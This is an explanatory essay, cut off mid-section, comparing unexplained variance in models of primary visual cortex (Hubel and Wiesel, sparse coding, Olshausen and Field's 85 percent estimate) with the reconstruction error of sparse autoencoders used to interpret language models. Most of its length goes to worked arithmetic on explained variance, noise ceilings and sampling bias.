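# Unexplained variance in visual cortex and in sparse dictionaries of neural networks

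## Receptive fields, dictionaries and explained variance

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, which arrive through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). Many V1 neurons respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation in one small part of the visual field. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered these responses in cats in the late 1950s, and V1 became the standard example of a brain area that scientists can describe cell by cell. In 2004 and 2005, however, the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen and the psychologist David Field estimated that about 85 percent of V1's function was still unaccounted for. Their estimate combines the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had studied with the share of response variance that models explained in those neurons, so it is not itself a share of variance.

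Researchers who study artificial neural networks also face unexplained variance. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to break these lists into meaningful parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn a dictionary of recurring patterns and rebuild each activation from a few of them. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and researchers call the missing part dark matter. Neuroscientists and SAE researchers both report how much variance they explain, but they mean different things by it, first of all because they set out to predict different things.

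### Simple and complex cells

In 1953 Stephen Kuffler shone small spots of light on the cat's retina and found that each ganglion cell, which sends the retina's output to the brain, has a circular receptive field, a patch of the visual field in which light changes the cell's firing. Light in the centre of the patch raises the firing and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, applied the method to V1, also called the striate cortex. They anaesthetized 24 cats, paralysed the eye muscles to keep the gaze still, and pushed a sharpened, lacquered tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the electrical impulses of a single cell. They then moved spots of light about and marked on paper where light raised the firing and where it suppressed it. They recorded several hundred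 cells and based their findings on 45, each of which they watched for two to nine hours.

The maps looked nothing like the retina's. In one cell, light on a vertical strip one degree wide and four degrees long suppressed firing, and the cell fired a burst when the light went off. (A degree is roughly the width of a finger at arm's length.) Light on either side of the strip excited the cell, and a spot covering the whole field had no effect. Another cell had a central excitatory strip and responded strongly to an upright slit of light one degree by eight. The same slit laid horizontally had no effect, even though it crossed the centre of the field, where a small spot gave a weak response. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by addition and cancellation, since the upright slit filled the excitatory strip without touching the flanks, while the horizontal one covered a little of the strip and much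 of the inhibitory area.

Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported on 303 cells from 40 cats and sorted them into two classes. They put 233 cells in the class of simple cells, which they defined by four properties:

1. The field divides into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions.
2. Light adds up within each region, so that a larger spot inside it has a larger effect.
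3. Excitatory and inhibitory regions counteract each other.
4. A map of the regions predicts the responses to stationary or moving spots of other shapes.

The last property matters most for later work because it is a claim about stimuli that the experimenter has not yet shown, whereas the other three describe what an experimenter saw with small spots. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that one could usually predict responses "in a qualitative way", but they did not quantify the prediction errors. They had also studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and mapped the regions of these cells with less certainty. They conceded that some of these cells might have shown complex properties on closer study.

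The remaining 70 were complex cells, and for these the spot method failed. Small spots often had no effect, or gave a mixed response everywhere in the field. Trial and error with other shapes worked better. One cell fired to a slit anywhere in its field if the slit had a particular oblique orientation, and a turn of more than five or ten degrees greatly weakened the response. Another responded to a vertical edge across a region about 16 degrees long. A third gave almost no response to any light from the projector, but responded when the experimenters placed a piece of black tape against the bright screen. Unlike a simple cell, which responds only when the stimulus has both the right orientation and the right position, a complex cell tolerates a shift in position. Hubel and Wiesel recognized that an experimenter working by trial and error may overestimate or underestimate how complicated the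 best stimulus is, which makes the description of the cell less precise.

Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a wiring scheme. Several LGN cells whose circular fields lie along a line could converge on one cortical cell, giving it the elongated field of a simple cell. Several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions could then converge on a complex cell, so that an edge of that orientation anywhere in the complex cell's field would excite at least one of the simple cells. They warned against taking this conjecture literally, since they had no direct evidence of how the cortex transforms its input.

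The cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded may not have been typical of V1. In 1959 they acknowledged that their sample was small, that the electrode may have missed the smaller cells, and that it could easily have passed by cells that do not fire without a stimulus. For the 1962 study they kept stimulating the retina while the electrode advanced, which revealed some silent cells. Every uninjured cell eventually responded to something, though some took several hours of searching. The proportions also depended on where and how they recorded. In rhesus monkeys, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) could establish only 25 of 272 cells as definitely simple, about 9 percent, compared with 77 percent in the cat. They doubted that 9 percent was the true proportion, since simple cells in the monkey seemed to be small and hard to isolate, and some electrode tracks stopped short of the layers that hold most of them.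 Olshausen and Field's 85 percent depends on two separate unknowns, the share of cells that an electrode finds and how accurately those cells are described.

### Neurons as feature detectors

The discovery led to what Robertson (2009), in *A celebration of the 50th anniversary*, called a revolution in the understanding of visual processing, and to a Nobel Prize in 1981. It also encouraged a general theory of what sensory neurons are for. On this theory, each neuron is a feature detector that signals that one particular pattern is present, and neurons at each stage combine detectors from the stage before to detect more elaborate patterns. Hubel and Wiesel themselves speculated that if complex cells with suitable orientations projected to a cell of still higher order, that cell might respond to a whole shape wherever it fell on the retina.

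Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had worked on the frog's retina, gave the theory its most explicit form over about a decade. Barlow (1961) set out three hypotheses about the relays between the sense organs and the rest of the brain. They might detect "passwords" that have special significance for the animal, act as filters that other parts of the nervous system can adjust, or recode the highly redundant sensory input into a more economical form. By the end of the decade, the frog was a famous example of the password idea. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues had reported in 1959 that each of five classes of its retinal ganglion cells responds to its own pattern in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) described this as feature extraction, which engineers were then coming to see as a necessary first step in recognizing patterns.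 He recalled that he had hardly believed the claim at first.

Barlow's 1972 essay on a "neuron doctrine" for perception set out five propositions, which he called dogmas. According to Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, the first is that understanding nervous function requires looking at the interactions between cells, not at a coarser or finer level. Barlow also proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. In his view, perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons. He thought each one represents a pattern about as complex as the things that words name, and that a high firing rate means high certainty that the pattern is present.

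This doctrine contains two separable ideas, that a single neuron's firing has a meaning a person can state and that few neurons are active at any moment. To test the first, experimenters had to measure how well the stated meaning predicted the firing, and for that they needed a formula.

### The linear filter and the energy model

By 2005 a group of modellers who recorded from the retina, the LGN and the cortex had adopted prediction as the test of knowledge. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, argued that scientists know what a visual neuron does once they can predict its response to arbitrary stimuli, natural scenes included. Most models of the early visual system start with a linear filter, which is Hubel and Wiesel's map with a number in place of each mark. Let $s_x$ be the brightness of the image at position $x$, relative to the average,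 and let $w_x$ be the weight of the receptive field at that position, positive where light excites the cell and negative where it suppresses it. The filter's output is

$$L = \sum_x w_x s_x .$$

A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the model passes $L$ through a threshold or a one-sided square:

$$r = \max(0,\; L - \theta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \max(0,\; L)^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the predicted firing rate and $\theta$ the threshold. The standard model of V1 adds division by the activity of neighbouring neurons, which keeps responses within bounds when contrast rises.

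A field three positions wide, with weights −1, 2, −1, shows how this reproduces the simple cell. A bright bar on the middle position (0, 1, 0) gives $L = 2$. Uniform light (1, 1, 1) gives 0, just as a spot over the whole field had no effect on Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Light on one flank gives −1, which the threshold turns into a response of zero. All four properties in the definition of a simple cell follow from the sum, and the prediction is now quantitative.

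The same small field shows why calling a neuron a detector can be misleading. A bar of half the brightness (0, 0.5, 0) gives $L = 1$, and so does a full-strength edge that lights the middle and one flank (0, 1, 1). You therefore can't tell a dim bar from a bright edge from this neuron's firing alone. A linear filter gives graded responses to every image that partly resembles its weights, but "this neuron detects bars" describes only the image that produces the strongest response.

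To find the weights, an experimenter shows the animal random flicker or noise and averages the images that came just before each spike. For a neuron with a single filter, this average recovers the filter within one recording session. The procedure fails for complex cells because they fire in response to both a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place, and the two cancel in the average.

Modellers therefore give the complex cell two filters. In the energy model both filters have the same orientation and the same spacing of light and dark stripes, but the stripes of one sit a quarter of a cycle to the side of the other's. The model squares both outputs and adds them:

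$$r = L_1^2 + L_2^2 .$$

Suppose the image is a grating of contrast $c$, and let the angle $\varphi$ say where its stripes fall. The first filter's output is then close to $cA\cos\varphi$ and the second's to $cA\sin\varphi$, where the constant $A$ depends on how well the orientation and spacing match. Squared and summed, they give

$$r = c^2A^2(\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi) = c^2A^2 ,$$

and the position has dropped out. The response depends on orientation, spacing and contrast, which is Hubel and Wiesel's description of a complex cell in one line. Their wiring scheme survives as well. The square of a number equals the one-sided square of that number plus the one-sided square of its negative, so an energy unit is the sum of four simple cells with staggered fields.

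The energy model does not fit every complex cell. Its output stays the same when light and dark are swapped, but the cell with the 16-degree field responded differently to the two versions of an edge. It fired when the experimenters switched on an edge with its bright side to the left, but when the bright side was to the right, it fired only when they switched the light off. Hubel and Wiesel had classified this cell as complex before the energy model was proposed.

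### Total variance, explainable variance and the noise ceiling

With a formula in hand, an experimenter can show new images, compare the predicted responses with the recorded ones, and ask how much of the variation the model accounts for. Explained variance is that share, on data that the experimenter did not use to fit the model:

$$\text{explained share} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (r - \hat r)^2}{\text{variance of } r} ,$$

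where $r$ is the recorded response and $\hat r$ the prediction. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average response scores 0.

No model that looks only at the stimulus can score 1 on a real neuron, because cortical neurons do not give the same response twice. Hubel and Wiesel already noted some variation when they repeated identical stimuli. Write the response to image $i$ on trial $j$ as an average response to that image plus a deviation on that trial:

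$$r_{ij} = \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij} .$$

If the deviations do not depend on the image, the total variance is the variance of the $\mu_i$ plus the variance of the $\varepsilon_{ij}$. The variance of the $\mu_i$ is the explainable variance, the part that repeats when the stimulus repeats. The noise ceiling is the best score a stimulus-based model could reach. For single trials, it is the explainable variance divided by the total variance.

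Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 5 repeats from trial to trial, and a model predicts 2. The model explains 20 percent of the total variance and 40 percent of the explainable variance. No model of the stimulus could explain more than 50 percent of the total, so of the 8 units left unexplained, 5 are unpredictable from the stimulus and 3 are variance that a better model could capture. The same result can therefore be reported as 80 percent or 60 percent unexplained.

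Averaging over trials changes the score again. If the experimenter shows each image 20 times and compares the model with the mean response, the noise variance shrinks from 5 to 0.25 and the total variance becomes 5.25. The ceiling rises to about 95 percent, and the same model scores 38 percent. Some studies report the correlation between prediction and response instead of its square. On single trials this model has a correlation of about 0.45, against a ceiling of about 0.71. The ratio of the two is 0.63, and squaring it gives 40 percent again.

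Experimenters can't observe $\mu_i$ directly, so they have to estimate the explainable variance from repeats. One way is to show the whole set of images twice and take the covariance between the two runs. Noise that is independent between runs adds nothing to the covariance on average, which leaves the part that both runs share. With too few repeats, the estimate is uncertain, and so is any percentage computed from it.

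Carandini and colleagues describe a model that performed well on a ganglion cell in a guinea pig's retina. They fitted a linear filter and a fixed output curve to 100 seconds of responses to a flickering spot, then tested the model on a new flicker sequence played 20 times. It captured 81 percent of the variance in the averaged response. The test sequence had the same contrast and average brightness as the one used to fit the filter, and they expected performance to fall off quickly if almost any aspect of the stimulus, such as its contrast, changed. The share of variance a model explains depends on the stimuli as well as the neuron. A filter may do well on flicker or gratings and badly on films of natural scenes, and which of these counts as "V1 explained" is a matter of judgment.

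The noise term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ also includes more than randomness. It covers everything other than the stimulus that varies between trials, including the depth of anaesthesia (which Hubel and Wiesel saw weaken their cells' responses), small eye movements in awake animals, and signals that reach V1 from other parts of the cortex. Some of that activity may well serve a function. Dividing by the explainable variance is the fair way to grade a model that predicts responses from the stimulus, but it ignores these other influences.

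### Sparse coding

Receptive-field models describe what V1 neurons respond to but do not explain why. Barlow's hypothesis offered an explanation, that early sensory neurons recode their input to remove redundancy. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) traces this idea to Barlow and to Fred Attneave, who suggested in 1954 that the goal of perception is an efficient representation of the incoming signal. Natural images are highly redundant because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, and the images people see are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who knows the statistics of natural images should be able to derive the receptive fields without recording from neurons.

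Olshausen and Field did this in 1996. They assumed that an image is a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set, and let a computer find the set. In the notation of the slides in which Olshausen, in *What I think the other 85% is doing*, later presented the model, an image $I$ is

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y) + \nu(x,y) .$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a small picture, an element of the dictionary. The coefficient $a_i$ is the amount of it that the image contains, and $\nu$ is whatever remains, which the model treats as noise. For each image the computer chooses the coefficients that minimize

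$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \sum_i S(a_i) .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, where $S$ grows with the size of a coefficient. A common choice for $S$ is the absolute value, $|a_i|$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

Learning alternates between two steps. The first finds the best coefficients for a batch of image patches while keeping the dictionary fixed. The second adds a small fraction of the residual, the patch minus its reconstruction, to each active element in proportion to that element's coefficient. Over many patches, the elements move toward structure that the dictionary has repeatedly failed to capture. The procedure also has to control the size of the elements, because doubling an element and halving its coefficient lowers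 the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Trained on photographs of natural scenes, the procedure produced elements that look like the receptive fields of simple cells, which are small, oriented, striped patches, each at its own position and scale. Olshausen and Field did not build edges into the model. The dictionary in Olshausen's slides has 200 elements for patches of 12 by 12 pixels, so it is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than pixels. V1 is far more overcomplete, and Olshausen put the ratio at roughly 25 to 1 in the cat.

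In this account, a neuron's response, unlike a linear filter's, depends on how well other neurons already account for the image. Suppose an image consists of exactly one element, $\phi_1$, and a second element, $\phi_2$, overlaps with it so much that linear filters shaped like the two elements would give responses of 1 and 0.8. Under sparse coding with the absolute-value penalty and $\lambda = 10$, the best coefficients are 0.9 and 0. The second coefficient is zero because the first element already accounts for the image, and a nonzero value would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error term. In the network version of the model, inhibition between units with overlapping elements silences the second unit. Mapping receptive fields one cell at a time will miss this dependence on other neurons.

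The penalty that makes the code sparse also lowers the best coefficient in the example to 0.9, although the true one is 1, so a tenth of the image's amplitude stays in the residual even though the dictionary contains the right element. Some of what a sparse dictionary fails to rebuild therefore results from the method, and some may be structure the dictionary lacks.

Olshausen listed several defects of his own model. A small change in the image could drastically change the set of active elements. The model assumes that the coefficients are independent, but in natural images they are strongly dependent. It was also unclear how to stack such a linear model into a hierarchy. The model's elements strikingly resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in shape, but a dictionary may rebuild photographs almost perfectly and still predict a given neuron's firing poorly, because reconstruction error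 measures unexplained variance in images rather than in neural responses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in small pieces, called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of up to a few thousand numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so many researchers suppose that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that each activation is a sum of a few such directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Olshausen and Field modeled photographs in the same way, and the tool for finding the directions is similar to theirs.

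A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes a much longer vector $h$ with $m$ numbers, its latents, most of which are zero. This first half is the encoder:

$$h(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) .$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one linear filter for each latent, the vectors $b$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Each latent is, in other words, a linear filter followed by a threshold, the same form as the model of a simple cell. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

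$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and each active latent adds its own column in proportion to its value. Training minimizes the squared error plus a sparsity penalty, averaged over many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + S(h(x)) .$$

The designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and is trained with a fixed penalty for each active latent. Researchers measure the resulting sparsity by $L_0$, the average number of active latents per activation. One SAE that Engels and colleagues examined has about 16,000 latents, of which about 60 are active at a time.

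The main difference between an SAE and the 1996 model is how the coefficients are computed. For every image, Olshausen and Field searched for the set of coefficients that minimized reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. An SAE computes its latents in a single pass, and each latent's filter is applied without taking the other latents' contributions into account. This is faster, but it can leave some error that a search with the same dictionary would have removed.

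The reconstruction error is the original activation minus the rebuilt one:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x} .$$

To turn the error into a single number, researchers divide its average squared length by the total variance of the activations. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2} = 1 - R^2 ,$$

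where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $R^2$ is the explained share. If the activations have a total variance of 10 and the average squared error is 2, the FVU is 0.2. Dark matter, in the sense in which Engels and colleagues use the term, is this unexplained variance. There is no noise ceiling to correct for, because a network that receives the same text again computes the same activations, up to rounding.

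The FVU of a vector depends on how its coordinates are combined. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances 99 and 1, and the SAE leaves a mean squared error of 9.9 in the first and explains none of the variance in the second. Dividing the total error by the total variance, as the formula above does, gives an FVU of 10.9 percent. Computing the FVU for each coordinate and averaging gives 55 percent. Engels and colleagues average $R^2$ across dimensions when they test how well a linear map predicts a whole vector.

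The larger difference from V1 is that an SAE receives the same vector it has to reconstruct, whereas a model of a V1 neuron receives the image and must predict the neuron's response. If an SAE could use all its latents at once, it could copy its input and reach an FVU of zero. Reconstruction is hard only because the number of active latents is limited, so an FVU is hard to interpret unless it is reported with $L_0$ and the dictionary size.

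## The argument that 85 percent of V1 is unexplained

Van Hemmen and Sejnowski invited 23 experts to formulate one open problem each for *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (2006), a book modeled on the list of problems that the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900. Olshausen and Field contributed the chapter "What Is the Other 85 Percent of V1 Doing?", which was in press by 2004. According to Olshausen's list of papers, *Publications*, the chapter was an earlier version of their journal article "How Close Are We to Understanding V1?" (2005). Olshausen also gave the argument in lecture slides in 2004 and in his part of the 2005 review by Carandini and colleagues.

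Olshausen accepted that much of the available data supports the standard model of V1, but he argued that nobody knew how well the model accounts for the whole population of V1 neurons when an animal looks at natural scenes that change over time. He and Field estimated that 85 percent of V1 is unexplained and named five problems behind this gap: biased sampling, biased stimuli, biased theories, the dependence of V1 neurons on each other and on context, and "ecological deviance", by which they meant the failure of the models on natural scenes.

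### The arithmetic

The slides, Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, show how the number came about. He estimated how many V1 neurons experimenters miss, and why:

- 5 to 10 percent produce spikes too small for the electrode to pick up.
- 5 to 10 percent do not respond to the stimuli, so experimenters pass them over.
- 50 to 60 percent fire too rarely for experimenters to notice them.

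The share of neurons that remains depends on how much these groups overlap. If they do not overlap, they add up to between 60 and 80 percent of the neurons, which leaves 20 to 40 percent. If they overlap only by chance, the share left is the product of the shares outside each group, which is between 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 32 percent and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 45 percent. Olshausen allowed for some overlap and settled on 40 percent, which he called a generous estimate.

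For the neurons that experimenters do study, he put the share of response variance that models explain under natural conditions at 30 to 40 percent. Multiplying this by the 40 percent of neurons studied gives 12 to 16 percent, which leaves 84 to 88 percent unexplained, or roughly 85. His final chart shows this as a square, with the proportion of cells studied along one side, the variance explained along the other, and the part that neuroscientists understand as a small rectangle in one corner.

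The result moves a good deal with its inputs. The table gives the percentage left unexplained for different combinations:

| Neurons adequately sampled | Models explain 20% | Models explain 30% | Models explain 40% | Models explain 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| 40% | 92 | 88 | 84 | 68 |
| 60% | 88 | 82 | 76 | 52 |
| 100% | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 |

If 40 percent of V1's neurons have been sampled, even models that explained 80 percent of the variance in those neurons would leave two thirds of V1 unaccounted for, because the other 60 percent are unsampled. Most of that 60 percent comes from the firing-rate estimate. Without it, the other two losses would leave 81 to 90 percent of the neurons sampled, and the unexplained share would fall to between 64 and 76 percent.

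The variance figure is also uncertain. In the slides, Olshausen lists 20 to 30 percent, from a 1999 result by David, Vinje and Gallant, but plots 30 to 40 percent. In the review by Carandini and colleagues, he credits 30 to 40 percent to a 2004 study by David and colleagues. Jack Gallant, who worked on that study, says in his part of the review that it explained about 20 percent of total variance. Gallant also gives a figure of about 40 percent, from a later study, but that is a share of explainable variance. If the 2004 figure is 20 percent, the unexplained share of V1 would be 92 percent instead of 85.

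Only two of the five problems, biased sampling and ecological deviance, enter the product. The other three are reasons the models might do badly or look better than they are.

### Neurons that electrodes miss

An experimenter searching for cells with a single electrode moves it until spikes appear, so neurons that fire often are easier to find than mostly silent ones. Olshausen and Field used the brain's energy supply to judge how many silent neurons there are. Every spike uses energy, because the neuron must then pump ions back across its membrane. Studies of this energy budget, which Olshausen cites in the review by Carandini and colleagues, put the average firing rate in primate cortex at about one spike per second or less. Yet in many published studies the recorded neurons fire well above that rate even without a stimulus. If the estimate is right, the recorded neurons must be an unusually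 active minority.

Olshausen modelled the bias by supposing that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with many slow neurons and a few fast ones. Suppose the true average rate is $m$ and experimenters find only the neurons that fire faster than a threshold $T$. Then

$$\text{share of neurons found} = e^{-T/m}, \qquad \text{average rate recorded} = m + T .$$

If the true average is one spike per second, a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 spikes per second would miss 50 to 60 percent of the neurons, and the recorded average would be 1.7 to 1.9. If experimenters recorded an average of 3 spikes per second, the implied threshold would be 2 and they would have found only 14 percent of the population, so on these assumptions Olshausen's estimate is, if anything, cautious. But the result depends on the ratio of threshold to average. He also plotted a population with an average of 4 spikes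 per second, for which a threshold of 0.9 misses only about 20 percent. Real experiments also have no sharp threshold, since a patient experimenter finds slower cells.

Direct evidence came from other parts of the brain. Some researchers implant electrodes permanently and record whatever is nearby. Others stimulate a neuron's outgoing fibre, which sends a spike back to the cell body and reveals a cell that might otherwise never fire. Slow neurons are much more common in recordings made with these methods. Olshausen's examples of very sparse firing include a song-control area of the zebra finch, the motor cortex of rabbits and the part of rat cortex that serves the whiskers. He wrote that V1 neurons would need new study "if the same is true for V1", so the figure of 50 to 60 percent for V1 is based on the energy budget and on analogy.

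The share of neurons missed because they did not respond is small by comparison. Some of them may have been missed because few experimenters have the patience to search for hours for a stimulus that drives one cell, as Hubel and Wiesel sometimes did.

### Stimuli and theories

Experimenters have mapped V1 mostly with spots, bars, gratings and noise. These stimuli are ideal for a linear system, whose response to a sum of stimuli is the sum of its responses to each, so a modest set of tests can characterize it fully. But V1 neurons are nonlinear because they have spike thresholds, adapt to earlier stimuli, and may apply a separate threshold in each branch of the dendrites that collect their inputs. Connections between neurons add more nonlinearity, and no general method exists for characterizing an arbitrary nonlinear system from a limited set of tests.

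Testing everything is out of the question. Olshausen counted the possible images in a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey. Each pixel takes 6 bits, so the patch takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits, and the number of different patches is

$$2^{384} \approx 4 \times 10^{115} .$$

At a thousand patches per second, an experimenter could show about $3 \times 10^{12}$ patches in a hundred years. This count leaves out colour, movement and everything outside a tiny window.

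The count rules out testing every stimulus, but a good model is still possible because a linear filter for the same patch has only 64 weights. Every experimenter therefore has to assume something about the nonlinearity and about which stimuli matter. Olshausen and Field assumed that the nonlinearities relevant to vision are most likely to appear when the visual system sees the kind of images it evolved to handle. Experimenters had long avoided natural scenes as too variable and uncontrolled. Olshausen expected that better statistical descriptions of natural images would soon let experimenters build controlled stimuli with natural structure.

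Part of his complaint about theories was that neuroscience rewards tidy stories, so investigators publish where a theory fits the data and seldom where it fails. His main example was the division of V1 neurons into simple and complex cells. His slides reproduced a page by Skottun and colleagues (1991), who drifted gratings across the receptive fields of V1 neurons. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell's firing stays fairly steady, so the ratio of the fluctuating part of the response to its average separates the two types. Skottun and colleagues found that nearly all cells with a ratio above 1 were also simple by the older criteria, and nearly all those below 1 were complex.

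Olshausen cited later studies, from 2002 and 2004, that questioned whether two clusters in such a ratio mean two kinds of cell. The spike threshold, for instance, could exaggerate small differences in input and split a continuous population into two clusters. If so, the textbook classes are partly a product of the measurement. This is a stronger objection to the classification than to receptive-field models as predictors, since a model can fit a neuron that mixes the two kinds of response.

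Olshausen also attacked the idea that simple and complex cells signal edges and corners. He wrote in the review by Carandini and colleagues that, despite much effort in computer vision, it had "proven impossible to detect even the simple outline of an object" with filters resembling either type of cell. A shadow, a change of paint and the border of an object can all produce the same local pattern of light and dark, so a filter that covers only a small patch can't distinguish them, however well its shape matches an edge. An outline may also be missing where the object and its background are equally bright.

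He also doubted that a map of edges would be much use to the brain. Images come from three-dimensional surfaces that reflect light, and one surface usually hides part of another, so the cortex has to work out surfaces from a flat image. Deep neural networks have since become good at tracing outlines, but they combine filters across many layers and large parts of the image, so their success is consistent with his objection to single filters. The objection is also compatible with a weaker claim that a V1 neuron signals local contrast at one orientation and later areas determine what caused it. Such a neuron would be poor at detecting objects' edges, but a receptive-field model could still predict its responses well.

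### Context from outside the receptive field

Most fibres from the LGN end in layer 4 of V1, but they supply less than 5 percent of the excitatory input there, according to an anatomical study that Olshausen cites. Another study he cites found that LGN input accounts for less than 35 percent of a V1 neuron's response. In 2005 he estimated that 60 to 80 percent of a layer 4 neuron's response variance depends on other V1 neurons or on other inputs from outside the LGN. The upper end of that range matches a measurement of ongoing cortical activity by Arieli and colleagues.

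These figures describe where a neuron's input comes from, but they don't determine how much of its response a model of the stimulus could predict. The other V1 neurons also respond to the image, so a signal that reaches a cell through its neighbours may still be a fixed function of the image, though a more complicated one than a filter over a small patch.

Experimenters had studied this influence mainly with simple patterns. Knierim and Van Essen (1992) placed a short bar in the receptive field and surrounded it with other bars outside the field. Across 122 V1 cells, the surrounding texture cut the response by 34 percent on average. In 41 percent of the cells, the size of the effect depended significantly on the texture, and the great majority of those cells fired more when the surrounding bars differed in orientation from the central one. But there are too many possible surrounds to test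 them all, just as there are too many possible patches, so Olshausen wanted to know what natural surroundings do.

Vinje and Gallant (2000, 2002) tested that. They recorded from V1 neurons during films that imitate the sequence of images a neuron receives as the eyes jump from one point of a scene to the next. In one condition the film covered only the neuron's receptive field. In others it was two, three or four times as wide, which added the natural surroundings without changing the images inside the receptive field. For each condition they computed how many bits of information the neuron's spikes carried about which part of the film was on the screen.

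For one neuron in the pages that Olshausen reproduced, responses to a film covering only the receptive field carried 13.1 bits per second and 0.18 bits per spike. Responses to a film four times as wide carried 28.4 bits per second and 0.67 bits per spike. Dividing bits per second by bits per spike gives the firing rate, which fell from about 73 to about 42 spikes per second. An index of selectivity, which rises as a neuron concentrates its firing on fewer images, went from 13 to 51 percent. The surround strongly suppressed some responses and enhanced others, mainly the bursts just after a simulated eye movement.

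Lower firing alone would not prove a sparser code, because a neuron that fires less might also carry less information. Vinje and Gallant therefore predicted that the average information rate would not fall as the film's diameter increased. The rate rose modestly, with a clear increase at two and three times the receptive field's diameter and a marginal one at four times. Among neurons whose information rate changed significantly, increases were 3.4 to 3.8 times as common as decreases. At the largest size, average information per spike was 1.85 times its value when the film covered only the receptive field.

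Natural surroundings thus make V1 responses rarer and more informative, as a sparse code requires. The sparse coding model described earlier would produce this pattern, because a unit falls silent when another unit already accounts for the image. A more ordinary mechanism in the standard model might also produce it. That model divides a neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours, which can weaken many responses without any neuron accounting for the image in place of another. The enhanced responses are harder to explain by division alone.

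### Events that the models miss

Olshausen, Jonathan Baker, Shih-Cheng Yen and Charles Gray ran a direct test with natural films. They recorded from V1 in anaesthetized cats, used a noise-like sequence to measure each neuron's filter over space and time, and then showed film clips, including one from *The Big Lebowski*. They predicted each neuron's response by running the clip through its filter and adjusting four numbers (a scale, an offset, a threshold and an exponent) to fit the recorded response as closely as possible.

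For the 20 cells whose results Olshausen plotted, the correlation between prediction and response ranges from 0.03 to 0.79, with a median of about 0.28, which corresponds to 8 percent of the variance. Only four cells exceed 0.5. The test put the standard model at some disadvantage, because it left out the division by neighbouring neurons and took the filter from noise instead of from films. The correlations are also not corrected for noise in the recordings. But filter models did poorly outside vision too. Machens, Wehr and Zador (2004) could account for 11 percent of the response variance in the auditory cortex with such models. Much later, Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues, in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision*, described the understanding of sensory processing as far from complete, especially for natural stimuli.

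The kind of error mattered more to Olshausen than its size. He wrote in the review by Carandini and colleagues that in the LGN, the linear model predicts nearly every event in the response and mainly gets the size wrong. In V1, the model often underestimates the response, but it also misses many events completely and predicts events that never happen.

Suppose a model predicts 0, 4, 0 and 2 spikes at four moments and the neuron fires 0, 8, 0 and 4. Doubling the prediction fixes the error. If the neuron instead fires 5, 4, 0 and 0, no change of scale, threshold or output curve will fix it, because the same prediction of 0 would have to become 5 at one moment and 0 at another. The filter has discarded information that the neuron's response depends on, and no later step can restore it. Olshausen concluded that the mismatch would take "more than tweaking to resolve" and that a model of one V1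 neuron would have to include the activity of others recorded at the same time.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Missed events show that the filter is incomplete, but a second or third filter on the same image might account for them without reference to other neurons. Olshausen noted an exception in ferrets, where the linear model often captured the gist of V1 responses to still natural images shown briefly. The model's failures may therefore come largely from how V1 neurons respond over time.

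### Vision as inference

Olshausen and Field did not want to replace one filter with a longer list of corrections. They argued that a theory of V1 should start from the problem the cortex has to solve, and Olshausen's proposal, in the slides on what he thinks the other 85 percent is doing, was that vision is inference. The image on the retina is ambiguous, since many arrangements of surfaces and lights could have produced it, and the brain has to find the most plausible one. Bayes' rule states how:

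$$P(E \mid D) \propto P(D \mid E)\,P(E) .$$

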